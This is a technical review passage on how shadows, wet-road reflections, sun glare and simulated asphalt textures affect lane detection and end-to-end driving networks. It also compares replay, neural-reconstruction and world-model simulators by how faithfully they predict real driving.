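Shadows are a more ordinary hazard because they can produce shapes that closely resemble lane lines. Direct sun might light the ground five times as strongly as the sky alone, and white paint might reflect five times as much light as asphalt. A sunlit strip of bare asphalt between two shadows could then stand out as clearly as a painted line. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers cast two such strips onto a miniature road and moved a device running openpilot along it. Openpilot first detected the real markings, then mistook the bright strips for lane boundaries. It made the mistake earlier when the strips were brighter.

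In *LanEvil*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of everyday conditions. They built 94 scenes in CARLA and added 14 kinds of misleading detail, generally changing one factor at a time. The road-damage group contains cracks, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails. The other groups cover shadows, reflections, and road users who hide the lane lines. The tested networks were trained on 40,000 clean images.

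*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an expanded version of earlier work, reports that the accuracy of conventional lane detectors fell by an average of 5.3%. Their F1 score, which counts both missed lines and false ones, fell by 10.5%. Shadows did the most harm, reducing accuracy by 7.2%. Models that combine images with language lost only about 2% on their main score, and were affected most by other road users blocking the view. The scores measure different things, so the smaller loss does not mean that these models are safer.

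These averages are modest, but they don't show whether the errors were spread thinly over many frames or concentrated in a few long failures, which would be much worse for steering. Zhang and colleagues also ran openpilot and LMDrive, a driving model that uses language, in closed-loop simulation, and saw wrong decisions that led to crashes. This shows that the errors can matter, but the scenes were selected for difficulty, so the results can't be used to estimate a crash rate for normal roads.

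The researchers chose their categories partly from official crash records. The US and British databases they examined list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views as contributing factors. Most drivers in such records are human, so the databases are evidence that these conditions contribute to crashes, but not evidence about driving networks.

Small input images make cracks harder to distinguish from paint. A line 10 cm wide and 20 metres away covers about 0.29°, just over one pixel at the 3.9 pixels per degree of an early PilotNet input. At that size, a painted line and a strip of crack sealant have the same shape and differ only in brightness and colour. Sealant is normally darker than the road, but when the sun is low ahead, its smooth surface can shine and those differences may disappear.

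### Why simulated asphalt misleads

Simulated roads often repeat one small image of asphalt. If the image covers five metres of road, a car at 72 km/h passes the same stains four times a second. A network can learn to recognise that pattern, which doesn't exist outside the simulation.

Mütze and colleagues found this kind of effect in CARLA. Away from the boundaries between objects, their texture network labelled 90% of CARLA pixels correctly, compared with 83% for their shape network. On Cityscapes the shape network did better, with 89% against 75%. They explain that CARLA has few textures, so each one is a very good clue to the type of object it covers. Training there therefore strongly encourages a network to rely on texture, which is a much weaker clue on a real street.

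Too little wear on simulated roads is a separate problem. On a real road, tyres polish two tracks along each lane and oil drips between them, so these marks show where the lane is. A uniform simulated surface lacks both this cue and the cracks and old lines that could mislead the network, so the simulated road may be harder than the real one in some places and easier in others.

Reflections depend on the viewing angle, especially in the wet. A common approximation for the share of light that a smooth surface reflects like a mirror is

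R = R₀ + (1 − R₀)(1 − cos θ)⁵

where θ is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and R₀ is the share reflected straight back up, about 2% for water. From a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a smooth film of water reflects about 20% of the light at a point 5 metres ahead and 78% at 30 metres. A simulator that gives the road one fixed brightness leaves this out.

The water film can remove most of the contrast between lane paint and asphalt. Suppose dry asphalt reflects 10% of the light from an evenly grey sky and white paint reflects 50%, so the paint looks five times as bright. At 30 metres, the film adds a reflection with 78% of the sky's brightness to both, and lets through at most 22% of the light from underneath. The asphalt is then about 80% as bright as the sky and the paint 89%, so the paint is only 11% brighter than the road. Real water is seldom so smooth or continuous,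 but drivers heading towards a bright sky after rain do see lane lines vanish in this way. Making the asphalt look wet just by darkening it would instead make the paint easier to find.

No published experiment seems to change only the look of ordinary asphalt and measure how a driving network's steering responds. Zhang and colleagues came closest with their single-factor scenes, but their benchmark mainly scores lane detection, and its road-damage group includes guard rails as well as surface damage. Mütze and colleagues trained a network on a version of CARLA with a grey checkerboard on every object. It scored 27.0 on normal CARLA images, against 75.7 for a network trained on normal ones, but the change affected buildings and cars as much as the road and also removed colour. *ROADS*, from Volkswagen, randomized only the road texture in the training images for one of its steering networks,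 but did not test a finished network on the same road with different surfaces.

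## Simulators built from recorded drives and learned video, 2020 to 2026

NVIDIA's replay simulator kept the real asphalt and glare, but it had no depth information, so lamp posts appeared to lean whenever the viewpoint moved. Researchers have since added depth, first by estimating it from single images and later by reconstructing recorded streets in 3D. In a small test in Munich, a steering network completed its route in such a reconstruction, as it had on the real street, but failed every time with CARLA's graphics. However, reconstructions keep the sunlight from the day of the recording and handle lens flare badly. Models that generate driving video can produce other weather on request, but there is little evidence yet that driving networks react to generated glare as they do to real glare.

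### Adding depth to replayed video

VISTA, a simulator from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also starts from the recorded frame closest to the simulated car's position. A neural network then estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The software uses these distances to place the pixels in three-dimensional space and work out where they would appear from the simulated car (Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2020, *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*).

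Even rough distance estimates are a large improvement over assuming flat ground. In the earlier example, moving the camera half a metre sideways should have moved a parked car's door handle 25 pixels, but the flat-ground warp moved it only 8.3. If the network overestimates the distance by 10%, the handle moves 22.7 pixels.

A single frame does not show what is behind a parked van, so VISTA had to fill such gaps by interpolation. The recording camera covered 120° and the driving network received a narrower view, which left spare image at the sides. The simulated car could stray up to 1.5 metres from the recorded path and turn up to 15° away from it.

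Amini and colleagues trained their driving network by trial and error, without giving it the human driver's steering. The network earned a reward for every step until the car was more than a metre from the recorded path. It could still use PilotNet's shortcut of steering by traces of the warping, so the road test matters more than the scores in VISTA.

That test used a Toyota Prius at 20 km/h on more than 3 km of rural track, none of it in the training data. The track had no clear edges, plants growing through its cracks, and strong tree shadows. The network trained in VISTA drove more than 10 km without the safety driver having to take over. A network trained in CARLA with domain randomization needed a takeover every 220 metres, and one trained with Wayve's translation method needed one every 700 metres. If takeovers happen at random, the VISTA result is compatible with an average as low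 as 3 km between them, which is still much farther than the other two networks averaged.

The comparison is confounded because the networks also differed in how they learned. The VISTA network learned by trial and error, while the others learned from steering labels. The team also tested recovery by starting the car off-centre or at an angle. On average, the VISTA network recovered about twice as often as the next best network, which had learned by imitation from real images and shifted views.

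*VISTA 2.0* (Amini, Wang and colleagues, 2021) added lidar and event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. When a car turns, the whole scene moves across the image, so the pattern of changes shows how the car is already steering. Networks trained on such recordings could predict the driver's steering from that motion without using the road, and they failed in closed-loop tests. Amini and colleagues fixed this by having the simulated car make random movements during training, so that its current motion no longer predicted the correct steering. LeCun and colleagues had expected a similar fault in DAVE but never tested for it.

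### Radiance fields and Gaussian splats

Neural reconstruction combines all the frames of a drive into one three-dimensional model, so a later frame can supply what an earlier one could not show. The software renders the model from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the recorded image, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

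A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a function that gives a density σ and a colour c for every point in space. To render a pixel, the software takes samples along the line of sight and adds up their contributions:

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ,  with αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ) and Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here δᵢ is the spacing between samples, αᵢ is the share of light that sample i blocks, and Tᵢ is the share that gets past everything in front of it.

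Suppose a patch of asphalt has a brightness of 80 out of 255, but the fitting has left a faint wisp of brightness 220 in front of it. If the wisp has a density of 0.2 per metre and is half a metre thick, it blocks 9.5% of the light from the road. The road is opaque, so the pixel's brightness is 0.095 × 220 + 0.905 × 80, or about 93. The difference resembles a slight haze, which a person might not notice.

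Gaussian splatting replaces the function with a very large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. The software projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back with the same sum. For a round blob with opacity o and width s, centred r pixels away, the blocked share is

α = o · exp(−r² / 2s²)

Suppose a blob of white paint has a brightness of 240, an opacity of 0.8 and a width of 3 pixels. Three pixels from its centre, α is 0.8 × 0.61, or 0.49. The same asphalt behind it has a brightness of 80, so the pixel's brightness is 0.49 × 240 + 0.51 × 80, or about 158. The edge of a lane line therefore looks soft unless the model has many small blobs there.

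Splatting is fast because the software doesn't have to sample empty space. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator built at CaiNiao, Alibaba's logistics company. It rendered about 47 images per second, compared with one every five seconds for a radiance-field method. It can also simulate fisheye lens distortion.

NVIDIA's standard tool, NuRec, still needs about 75 minutes to fit a model of each scene. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network, trained on about 40,000 driving clips, that produces the ellipsoids directly in about 1.5 seconds. It represents a short scene with 2 to 6 million ellipsoids and gives moving road users simple paths, which are too coarse to show a pedestrian's legs moving.

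### Detectors on reconstructed streets

A rendering can look right to a person and still cause a network to make errors. Developers had tested earlier methods, including UniSim from the self-driving company Waabi, on fairly small sets of scenes. In 2024, Lindström, Hess and colleagues ran a larger test in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, using nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They held back some of the frames and reconstructed the streets from the rest with NeuRAD, a radiance-field method that some of them had helped to develop. They then compared how detectors performed on the held-back photographs and on renderings from the same positions.

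The scores below are mAP for three-dimensional boxes. The last two columns show detectors trained further, either on renderings or on photographs altered to look like renderings.

| Detector | Photographs | Renderings | Renderings, after training on renderings | Renderings, after training on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 24.5 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 29.3 | 26.1 |
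| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 31.7 | 33.0 |

FCOS3D's score fell by more than half on the same renderings that lowered BEVFormer's by a quarter. The gap therefore depends on the network as well as the simulator, so a simulator that suits one network may not suit another.

Further training helped all three detectors, and altering photographs takes much less work than reconstructing thousands of streets. On real photographs, BEVFormer lost less than a point, but PETR's score fell from 38.6 to 35.1 after training with renderings and to 31.4 after training with altered photographs. A developer who takes this approach also has to put the retrained detector in the car, because otherwise the simulator tests a different network from the one on the road.

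Lindström and colleagues then looked for a measure of image quality that predicts whether a detector will give the same output on a rendering as on the photograph. They tried four:

- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares two images pixel by pixel.
- SSIM compares local structure, such as contrast.
- LPIPS compares the features that a trained image network finds in the two images.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of such features across two whole sets of images.

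For BEVFormer without further training, the absolute correlation with agreement was about 0.5 for PSNR and SSIM, 0.66 for LPIPS and 0.67 for FID. FID is the most practical of these for a simulator because it doesn't need a photograph from the same position. But a correlation of 0.67 accounts for only about 45% of the variation, so a good FID score doesn't guarantee that a network will behave as it would on real images.

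### Away from the recorded path

Those renderings were the easiest kind, because they lay between frames the software had used for the reconstruction. In a closed-loop test the car also moves sideways. When Lindström and colleagues shifted the view by 2 metres, the adapted BEVFormer's score fell from 32.3 to 26.9, and the score of a network that maps lane lines and road edges fell from 59.2 to 39.6.

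Some of that loss may come from the mapping network's training rather than from worse rendering, because the training data contained few views from cars straddling the edge of the road. When the team turned the cameras by 90°, the network scored only 5.2 on streets in areas it had not trained on. Adding rotated renderings to its training data raised the score to 17.3, although the renderings were no better.

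A real photograph of the shifted view would help to separate the two causes. Zeng and colleagues had such photographs because their test data included drives along parallel lanes. They used PSNR, which is easier to interpret as an average brightness error e:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / e)

On the recorded path, their reconstructions reached a PSNR of 26.8 decibels, an error of about 12 brightness levels. On a smaller set of drives, the error was about 32 levels one lane away from the recorded path and 38 levels two lanes away. Small misalignments lower PSNR sharply, but these are still large errors.

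The team reduced these errors to about 24 and 25 levels with a diffusion model that repaired the shifted views, but each image took about 18 seconds to repair. When the team added the repaired images to the reconstruction and refitted it, most of the improvement remained and the simulator could still render 27 images per second. Another solution is to record more paths. *Apollo World* (2026) describes reconstructions that combine several drives through the same area, though drives on different days may have different shadows.

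Images that get steadily worse away from the recorded path could also bring back PilotNet's shortcut. A developer who repeatedly selects the networks that score best in a reconstruction might favour those that steer towards where the images are sharper.

### Comparisons with real drives

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) compared a network's driving in a real car with its driving in a reconstruction. As in the Munich test of altered images, a DAVE-2 network steered a Volkswagen Passat along an unmarked street with parked cars. This street was 450 metres long. The team then rebuilt its layout and parked cars in CARLA, where the same network drove using either CARLA's own graphics or images from Gaussian splatting.

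The network completed all three runs on the real street and all three in simulation with splatting. With CARLA's graphics, it failed all three after 20 to 23% of the route. The simulated car and road layout were the same in both versions, so the images must have caused the failures. The images differed in content as well as appearance, because the team had not yet added roadside elements to the CARLA street, while the splatted images came from a model of the recorded scene.

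The paths matched less well than the completion rates. With splatting, 67% of the car's positions were outside the driving corridor, by about half a metre on average, whereas the real car stayed inside it throughout. The simulated steering was also smoother than the real car's. Because the real car never failed, the experiment could not test whether a reconstruction reproduces failures, which is what developers most need it to do.

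Zeng and colleagues made a similar comparison on 50 clips in which their vehicle followed another vehicle or one cut in ahead of it. They measured how far the simulated vehicle ended up from where the real one had gone. As a baseline, they skipped the rendered sensor data and gave the planner the objects detected on the real drive, which left only the errors from simulated traffic and vehicle motion.

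| Drift in metres | Median, baseline | Median, rendered | 90th percentile, baseline | 90th percentile, rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, following | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Sideways, cut-in | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Along the road, following | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 3.33 |
| Along the road, cut-in | 3.19 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 5.36 |

Zeng and colleagues consider the added drift small compared with the average distances of 110 and 180 metres. That comparison is reasonable for drift along the road, but sideways drift should be compared with the width of the lane. In the worst tenth of the cut-in clips, the sideways drift was about a metre or more, enough to take the car in the earlier example out of its lane. Their system also used lidar, so a network with only cameras might drift more.

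In one row, the rendered version did better than the baseline, which suggests that errors from different parts of a simulator can cancel out. The images may therefore be inaccurate even when the total drift is small.

*Instant NuRec* compares NVIDIA's fast reconstructions with its slow ones by testing five driving-network configurations in 140 scenes, with six 20-second trials per scene. The five configurations ranked in the same order by collisions and departures from the road in both kinds of reconstruction. Two random rankings would match only once in 120 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be chance. But it shows only that the simulators agree with each other, and they could share errors because both use Gaussian splatting.

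### Using an imperfect simulator to estimate real performance

A simulator doesn't have to be accurate to be useful, as long as its results rise and fall with the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine a few expensive real tests with many cheap simulated ones. They run n scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and k further scenarios only in simulation. Their estimate of real performance is

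μ = F − β(Gₚ − Gₛ)

Here F and Gₚ are the average real and simulated results on the same n scenarios, and Gₛ is the average simulated result on the other k. The number β depends on how strongly the real and simulated results are related.

Suppose a car keeps an average of 1.40 metres from other road users in the real tests. The simulator gives an average of 1.60 metres for the same scenarios and 1.50 metres for a much larger set, so the real tests were evidently a little easier than usual. With β at 0.8, the estimate drops by 0.8 × 0.10 metres, to 1.32 metres. The simulator's error of 20 cm doesn't affect the estimate, because it appears in both simulated averages and cancels.

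With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate shrinks to a fraction

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

of what it would be with real tests alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With 100 paired scenarios and 900 simulated ones, a correlation of 0.5 removes 22% of the variance and a correlation of 0.9 removes 73%.

NVIDIA applied the method to AlpaSim, its open-source closed-loop simulator. In *Building Autonomous Vehicles That Reason with NVIDIA Alpamayo*, NVIDIA reports that simulated drives reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. By the formula, an 83% reduction requires a correlation of at least 0.91 and would give the same precision with about a sixth as many real tests. This is the most favourable published figure for how well a reconstruction predicts real driving, but NVIDIA does not name the measure or give the typical reduction.

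The method estimates an average over the conditions in the real tests. If few of those tests included a low sun, the simulator could simulate glare badly and still have a high overall correlation. Luo and colleagues also point out that rare events and known kinds of failure need separate tests.

AlpaSim came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or five hours of driving. It is also used in a public competition. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, the competition measures how long a network drives without an at-fault incident. In the version of AlpaSim that *Lao Siji* (2026) used to adapt openpilot, other road users repeat their recorded movements, as they did in NVIDIA's older replay simulator. The *Lao Siji* team chose its training recipe, and even its random seed, based on results from a set of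 AlpaSim scenes. The competition's hidden scenes are a fairer test, but they can't show whether a network has adapted to AlpaSim itself.

Almost all of this evidence comes from people testing their own simulators. They also chose different measures, so the results don't show which simulator is closest to reality.

### Sunlight, shadows and flare in a recording

A splat's colour combines the colour of the surface with the light that fell on it during the recording. If a tree shaded the lane, its shadow is stored in the road's colour. A simulated van that drives under the tree doesn't darken, and it casts no shadow unless the software adds one.

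Removing a recorded car also leaves flaws in the scene, such as its shadow and a gap where it hid the road. Zeng and colleagues cover these with patches from similar parts of the street. The result looks plausible, but it doesn't show the actual asphalt at that spot.

Shine on a wet road is harder to reproduce because it changes with the viewing angle. Splats can store a different colour for each direction, but a single drive records each patch of road from only a narrow range of directions. The software has to extrapolate how the road would look from the next lane.

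Lens flare and windscreen haze cause a different problem because they arise in the camera or on the windscreen, while the fitting procedure treats everything in the images as part of the outside world. Suppose a pale spot stays in the same part of the image while the car drives 40 metres. No fixed object nearby could do that, so the model may approximate the spot with a row of faint blobs, each in front of one of the camera's positions. A simulated car that takes a slightly different path would then see the blobs from the side or drive through them.

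Lindström and colleagues wrote that no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray, so they excluded night scenes and heavy rain. This cut the nuScenes validation set from 150 scenes to 111. Their figures therefore apply to fairly good conditions, and the gap is probably larger in the scenes they excluded.

*Instant NuRec* solves part of the problem by storing the sky as a distant picture around the whole scene, so the sun stays in the right direction as the car moves. When the team replaced this picture with a simpler sky model, the clouds and the sun disappeared. The method also learns one colour correction for each camera:

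c′ = Ac + b

where c is a pixel's colour, A is a table of nine numbers and b adds a constant. This can correct a colour cast or imitate an even haze. It can't produce glare that is dense near the sun and faint elsewhere, because every pixel gets the same correction. Nor can it shift red relative to green, so it can't separate a lens's colour fringes from the surfaces in the recording.

### Relighting

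To change the time of day, software has to separate the surface from the light. For a matt surface, brightness B is roughly the reflectance ρ multiplied by the incoming light E:

B = ρE

The recording gives only B. In the earlier shadow example, full sun was five times as strong as shade, so sunlit asphalt was as bright as shaded white paint. The software has to tell them apart from shapes and context. A second recording in different light would make this much easier.

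Relighting a shadow also amplifies its errors. If shaded asphalt has a brightness of 12 with random errors of 2, relighting it as sunlit asphalt multiplies both by five. The relit road then has a coarse grain that a real sunlit road lacks.

Several methods fit materials and lighting separately, and Zeng and colleagues mention them as an optional addition to their simulator. The researchers inserted a car scanned in one kind of light into a street recorded in another, and found that a diffusion model could partly replace these methods. They show example images but don't measure whether the new lighting is correct.

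NVIDIA uses generative models for the same purpose. Its *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes NuRec as the tool for reconstructing recorded scenes, and the models Cosmos and Cosmos-Dreams as the tools for varying weather and lighting. It does not compare a street relit for sunset with the same street recorded at sunset.

### World models

A world model generates video without needing a three-dimensional model of the street. It learns from recordings to produce the next frame from earlier frames and the car's movements:

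p(x₁, …, x_T) = ∏ p(xₜ | earlier frames, car's movement, other conditions)

In a closed-loop test, the simulator calculates where the car has moved and the world model generates the next frame. comma.ai now trains openpilot's driving network this way.

Many world models are diffusion models. During training, the software adds random noise ε to a recorded image, and a network has to estimate that noise from the noisy image z and the conditions c. The loss is

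‖ε − ε_θ(z, c, t)‖²

where t is the noise level and ε_θ is the network's estimate. In the recordings, the scenery slides to the right when the car turns left. A network that takes account of the car's movement can therefore estimate the noise better, and this is how it learns what steering does. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise in steps.

The conditions can include text. *DriveCamSim* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives its model the positions of road users, a map, the car's position, the camera's geometry and a short description with slots for the weather and time of day. The model learns what "rain" looks like from recordings with that label. Text is convenient but imprecise, because glare depends heavily on the sun's position, which a word such as "sunny" does not specify.

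Companies now offer or use such models for testing. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that NVIDIA's OmniDreams generates photorealistic scenes for closed-loop tests of rare situations. Wayve trained GAIA-2 on footage with different camera arrangements and frame rates, which should make it easier to use with more than one kind of car.

### Tests of generated images

Sun and colleagues tested their images on UniAD, a driving network that detects objects, maps the road and plans a path. Even when their model could copy details from nearby real frames, UniAD's detection score fell from 38.0 on photographs to 16.9 on generated images. Its score for finding the drivable road fell much less, from 69.1 to 58.6. The generated images' low resolution, 400 by 224 pixels, may explain some of this loss.

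The planned path's average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 1.05 to 1.15 metres. This small change is weak evidence of realism, because a planner can stay close to most human paths just by continuing at the current speed. In the same table, the share of plans that would hit something rose from 0.29% to 0.40%.

Two detection tests don't reliably show whether reconstructions or generated images are more faithful. BEVFormer lost 24% of its detection score on reconstructions and UniAD lost 56% on generated images, which suggests that reconstructions are more faithful where a recording exists. But the tests differed in detectors, resolution and weather, and FCOS3D lost 58% on reconstructions.

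A world model can also fail to respond to the car's movements. When Sun and colleagues turned the front camera 20° to the left, an older model called MagicDrive produced almost the same image. A car in such a simulator could steer off course and still receive a view of the road straight ahead. DriveCamSim avoids this by calculating which pixels in earlier frames could show the same point in space, and it generated the turned view correctly. It still fails when the camera moves or turns a long way.

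DriveCamSim shows that driving world models can handle small changes of viewpoint, although *Instant NuRec* argues that they can't be moved freely because they produce flat images instead of a three-dimensional scene. DriveCamSim keeps no lasting model of the street, and each new frame can depend on earlier generated ones, so an invented kerb may persist or drift during a test.

Some errors can't be traced without a real photograph for comparison. Sun and colleagues generated images for slightly altered cameras and ran another planner, SparseDrive, on them. Its detection score fell only from 19.6 to 19.1, but its planning error rose from 0.69 to 0.98 metres and its rate of planned collisions from 0.19% to 0.42%. The generated images may have been wrong, or SparseDrive may have responded as it would with real cameras in those positions. Nobody had photographed the streets with the altered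 cameras, so there was no way to tell which explanation was right.

The best argument for generating scenes is that developers can't record enough rare ones, and there is some evidence that generated scenes help with training. Zeng and colleagues added rare obstacles and reversing vehicles to reconstructed streets, with an optional diffusion model to blend them in, and used the results for half of the relevant training data. On real recordings, the system then found 69% of hanging chains, up from 37%, and 31% of signs, up from 12%. Precision for obstacles in general fell by about one point. A detector can learn the shape of a chain even if the light on it is slightly wrong, so this result doesn't show that the scenes are accurate enough for testing.

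Combining the two methods limits how much of the image is invented. *Apollo World* describes a simulator that can generate sensor images from renderings of a reconstructed street, so the buildings and kerbs come from a recording. The repaired views from neighbouring lanes are the best evidence for this approach because Zeng and colleagues checked them against real photographs, although they tested only changes of position and not changes of light.

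Some of the lighting in a generated image can be checked without a real photograph for comparison. On a flat road with the sun ahead, the shadows of upright posts lie along lines that meet at the point on the horizon directly below the sun. A post of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e) when the sun is at elevation e, so a 5-metre lamp post casts a shadow of about 36 metres when the sun is 8° up. The training loss for a diffusion model doesn't enforce either rule. Checking these rules can show that a generated sunset is wrong, but it doesn't test whether the amount of glare is right.

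## Sun glare, from research to crash investigations, 2020 to 2026

Sun glare has a clearer link to crashes on public roads than either road texture or chromatic aberration. A low sun can blot out part of an image, wash out the rest and make the camera darken it, and these effects need different remedies. Simulators often get the strength of glare wrong because it depends on the particular lens and windscreen and on the sun's actual brightness. Since October 2024, the US road safety regulator has been investigating crashes in which Tesla's camera-based driving software was running in glare, fog or dust. In early December 2026, the investigation was still open, with no finding of a defect.

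### What a low sun does to an image

A sensor pixel can hold only a limited amount of charge. Once it is full, or saturated, its value no longer depends on the scene. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, or 17 pixels at 32 pixels per degree, so it hides very little of the street. But scattered light can saturate a much larger area around it, and software cannot recover what was there from that frame alone.

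Further from the sun, the scattered light is too weak to fill the pixels but still adds to every value. This is veiling glare. Its effect on a lane marking is easy to calculate from the contrast between a bright area L₁ and a dark one L₂:

C = (L₁ − L₂) / (L₁ + L₂)

Suppose a lane line has a luminance of 3,000 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) and the asphalt next to it 1,000. The contrast is 2,000/4,000, or 0.5. Veiling glare of 8,000 cd/m² raises these values to 11,000 and 9,000 and lowers the contrast to 2,000/20,000, or 0.1.

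The difference between paint and asphalt is still 2,000 cd/m² with the veil. If each pixel collects one electron per cd/m², random variation in the arriving light gives that difference an error of about 63 electrons without the veil and 141 with it. The difference is about 32 times the noise without the veil and 14 times with it. The veil cuts contrast to a fifth of its original value but reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by only a little over half. A network that misses a line behind a moderate veil may therefore be failing to use information that it received.

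Light can also bounce between the glass surfaces inside a lens and form separate bright spots, often in a row across the image. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, explain that modern coatings reflect less than 1% of the light, and that this light has to bounce at least twice to reach the sensor. Each spot therefore typically carries less than a ten-thousandth of the source's light. But if the sun's disc has a luminance of 500 million cd/m², a plausible value at about 10° above the horizon, and the spot is ten times as wide as the disc, the spot could still add as much as 500 cd/m², half the luminance of the asphalt in the example.

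A wet road adds a reflection of the sun below the horizon. If a camera is 1.5 metres above a smooth film of water and the sun is 10° above the horizon, the sunlight reaching the camera reflects off a point about 8.5 metres ahead. The film reflects about 40% of that light, by the formula given earlier for wet asphalt. Real roads are rougher and spread the reflection into a long streak.

The camera's exposure control can make the problem worse. To keep a bright area near the sun from saturating, it shortens the exposure, which darkens the whole image. If the camera sets its brightest level to 100,000 cd/m² and divides the range evenly into 256 levels, the difference of 2,000 cd/m² between paint and asphalt spans only 5 levels, compared with 46 if the brightest level were 11,000 cd/m². Real cameras usually give more levels to dark areas, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. DAVE's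 cameras had this problem when the robot faced the sun.

Fog and dust also lower contrast, but they block light from the object as well as adding scattered light, and the effect grows with distance. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres and a luminance of 3,000 cd/m², the same lane line would have a contrast of about 0.33 at 10 metres and 0.08 at 50 metres. A veil from the windscreen depends on the sun's direction and hardly at all on the line's distance. A network could therefore handle fog by slowing the car until the visible distance is sufficient, but slowing down does not remove glare.

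### What better sensors can and cannot do

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a sensor can record at once. In decibels it is

DR = 20 log₁₀(L_max / L_min)

A solar disc at 500 million cd/m² is 2.5 million times as bright as a shaded road at 200 cd/m², a ratio of 128 decibels. Manufacturers of automotive sensors commonly quote a dynamic range of 120 to 140 decibels, so the best of them could in principle record both in one image. At midday the disc can be about three times as bright, which adds about 10 decibels, but it is then rarely in a front camera's view.

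Cameras can reach such figures by combining a short exposure with a long one. Anything that moves between the two exposures can appear twice or with false edges. An object crossing the image at 500 pixels per second moves 5 pixels in 10 milliseconds. Single-shot designs avoid this by collecting all the light during one exposure, for example with two areas of different sensitivity in each pixel. An area a hundred times less sensitive saturates at a hundred times the light, which extends the range by up to 40 decibels.

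However, a driving network needs an accurate picture of the road, not of the sun's surface. A wide dynamic range helps because the camera can capture detail in both a bright sky and a dark street, but it can't remove the veil, which forms before the light reaches the sensor. Even a perfect sensor would measure 11,000 and 9,000 in the example above, so the contrast would still be 0.1.

Increasing the exposure also has a limit. Liu and colleagues photographed a street at night with a phone camera, using exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, and simulated comparable scenes with a model of the same camera. In both the photographs and the simulations, cyclists became easier to see as the exposure increased, but at the longest exposure, flare from headlights behind them hid a significant part of them. A brighter image can therefore reveal one road user and hide another, depending on where the light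 is. Liu and colleagues compared the images by eye and did not test a detector, so the study does not establish the best exposure.

### Why simulated glare is often wrong

Glare depends heavily on how much light the windscreen scatters. At the brightness assumed above, the sun delivers about 34,000 lux to a surface facing it. If the glass and the dirt on it scatter 1% of that light evenly into a cone reaching 20° from the sun's direction, the veil is about 900 cd/m² and the contrast of the lane line falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Scattering about 9% produces the veil of 8,000 cd/m² and a contrast of 0.1. The same street at the same minute can therefore look quite different from a clean car and a dirty one, so a simulator can get the glare wrong even if it models the street and the sun exactly.

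*Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (2025) describes tests of glare in photography with two unusual lenses. One is a single piece of glass with a large aperture, and the other combines ordinary glass with a surface that has microscopic structures. Veiling glare lowered contrast and shifted colours across the whole image, adding to the blur each lens already produced. The researchers collected a separate dataset for each lens. A carmaker with several camera models might have to do much the same, and would also have to decide how much dirt to put on the cameras.

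Many tests use a simpler method and paint the glare onto a finished image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a recent benchmark, adds a soft white spot at a random position (cₓ, c_y):

I′ = clip(I + 255α · exp(−((x − cₓ)² + (y − c_y)²) / 2r²), 0, 255)

Here r is between 150 and 300 pixels, α is between 1.0 and 1.5, and the clip function cuts off values outside the normal range. With r at 200 and α at 1.25, asphalt with a value of 80 turns pure white within about 219 pixels of the centre. Beyond about 311 pixels, a lane line with a value of 160 stays the full 80 levels brighter than the asphalt. The formula doesn't lower the exposure, change the shadows or restrict the spot to places where the sun could be.

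This is still a useful stress test, because a planner that ignores a missing patch of road is faulty regardless of what caused the patch. But it can't show how the planner would perform in a real sunset. In the Munich tests on altered images, similar crude filters were good enough for training but only moderately good for predicting which conditions would make the car fail.

Liu and colleagues object to pasted flare because lens flare is a convolution, like the lens blur described earlier, so it depends on the true brightness and size of the source. An ordinary image does not record that brightness, since the sun and a sheet of white paper can both have the pixel value 255. A renderer that caps the sun's luminance at that of the lane line in the example would underestimate both the sun and the light scattered from its disc by a factor of about 170,000.

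Their own simulator starts from physical light levels. It follows light rays through a modelled street and stores the result as radiance at many wavelengths instead of as red, green and blue. Each of its 2,000 scenes consists of four such maps, one each for light from the sky, headlights, streetlights and other lamps. Light from separate sources simply adds up, so

L_total = Σ wᵢLᵢ

and changing the weights wᵢ turns day into dusk or night without tracing the rays again. The street, the cars and the pedestrians stay the same, much as in the *Grand Theft Auto* pairs described earlier, but here the brightness values have physical units.

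The next step is the lens. The software describes the aperture, dust and scratches by a function a and the lens's focusing errors by a function φ, and combines them into

w = a · exp(iφ)

The lens's point spread function is the squared magnitude of the Fourier transform of w. A polygonal aperture produces streaks, and dust and scratches spread light further. The software applies the point spread function for each wavelength, then adds lens distortion and darkening towards the corners. A sensor model validated in earlier laboratory tests converts the result into pixel values.

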